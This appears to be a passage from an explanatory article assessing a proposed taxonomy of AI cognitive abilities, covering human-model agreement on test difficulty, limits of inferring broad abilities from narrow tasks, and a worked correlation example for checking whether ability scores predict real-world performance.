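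The group also checked whether people and models found the same versions of the tests hard. Of the ten models, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people's patterns of difficulty as closely as people matched one another. The other eight showed little similarity or the opposite pattern. The check is useful because a test is less likely to measure the same ability in two groups if they find different parts of it hard, but eleven people are too few for precise estimates.

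The objection applies to some items on the list more than others. A model that gets an arithmetic problem right has solved it, whatever the test was originally for. The difficulty arises when testers infer a broad ability from a small task, such as flexibility from card sorting.

Burnell and colleagues call the taxonomy "very much a starting point" and say researchers still have to demonstrate its link to real-world performance. Some AI systems already have abilities that don't fit the taxonomy, such as perceiving distance with lasers.

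This is a reasonable position for a first version, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that lagging behind people on any of the ten "would clearly demonstrate" a lack of human generality. A low score demonstrates a weakness in an ability only if the test measures that ability. If GPT-5 did badly on the box test because it misread the images, its score would not show that it had poor working memory.

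Researchers could test the link to real-world performance by checking whether each score predicts something that a model's overall ability doesn't. Suppose overall ability correlates at 0.9 with planning scores and at 0.7 with success on long projects. Overall ability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 between planning scores and success. If the actual correlation were 0.6, planning scores would add almost nothing to the prediction, even though 0.6 looks like good evidence for scoring planning separately. A correlation of 0.8 would mean that planning scores contain useful information beyond overall ability.
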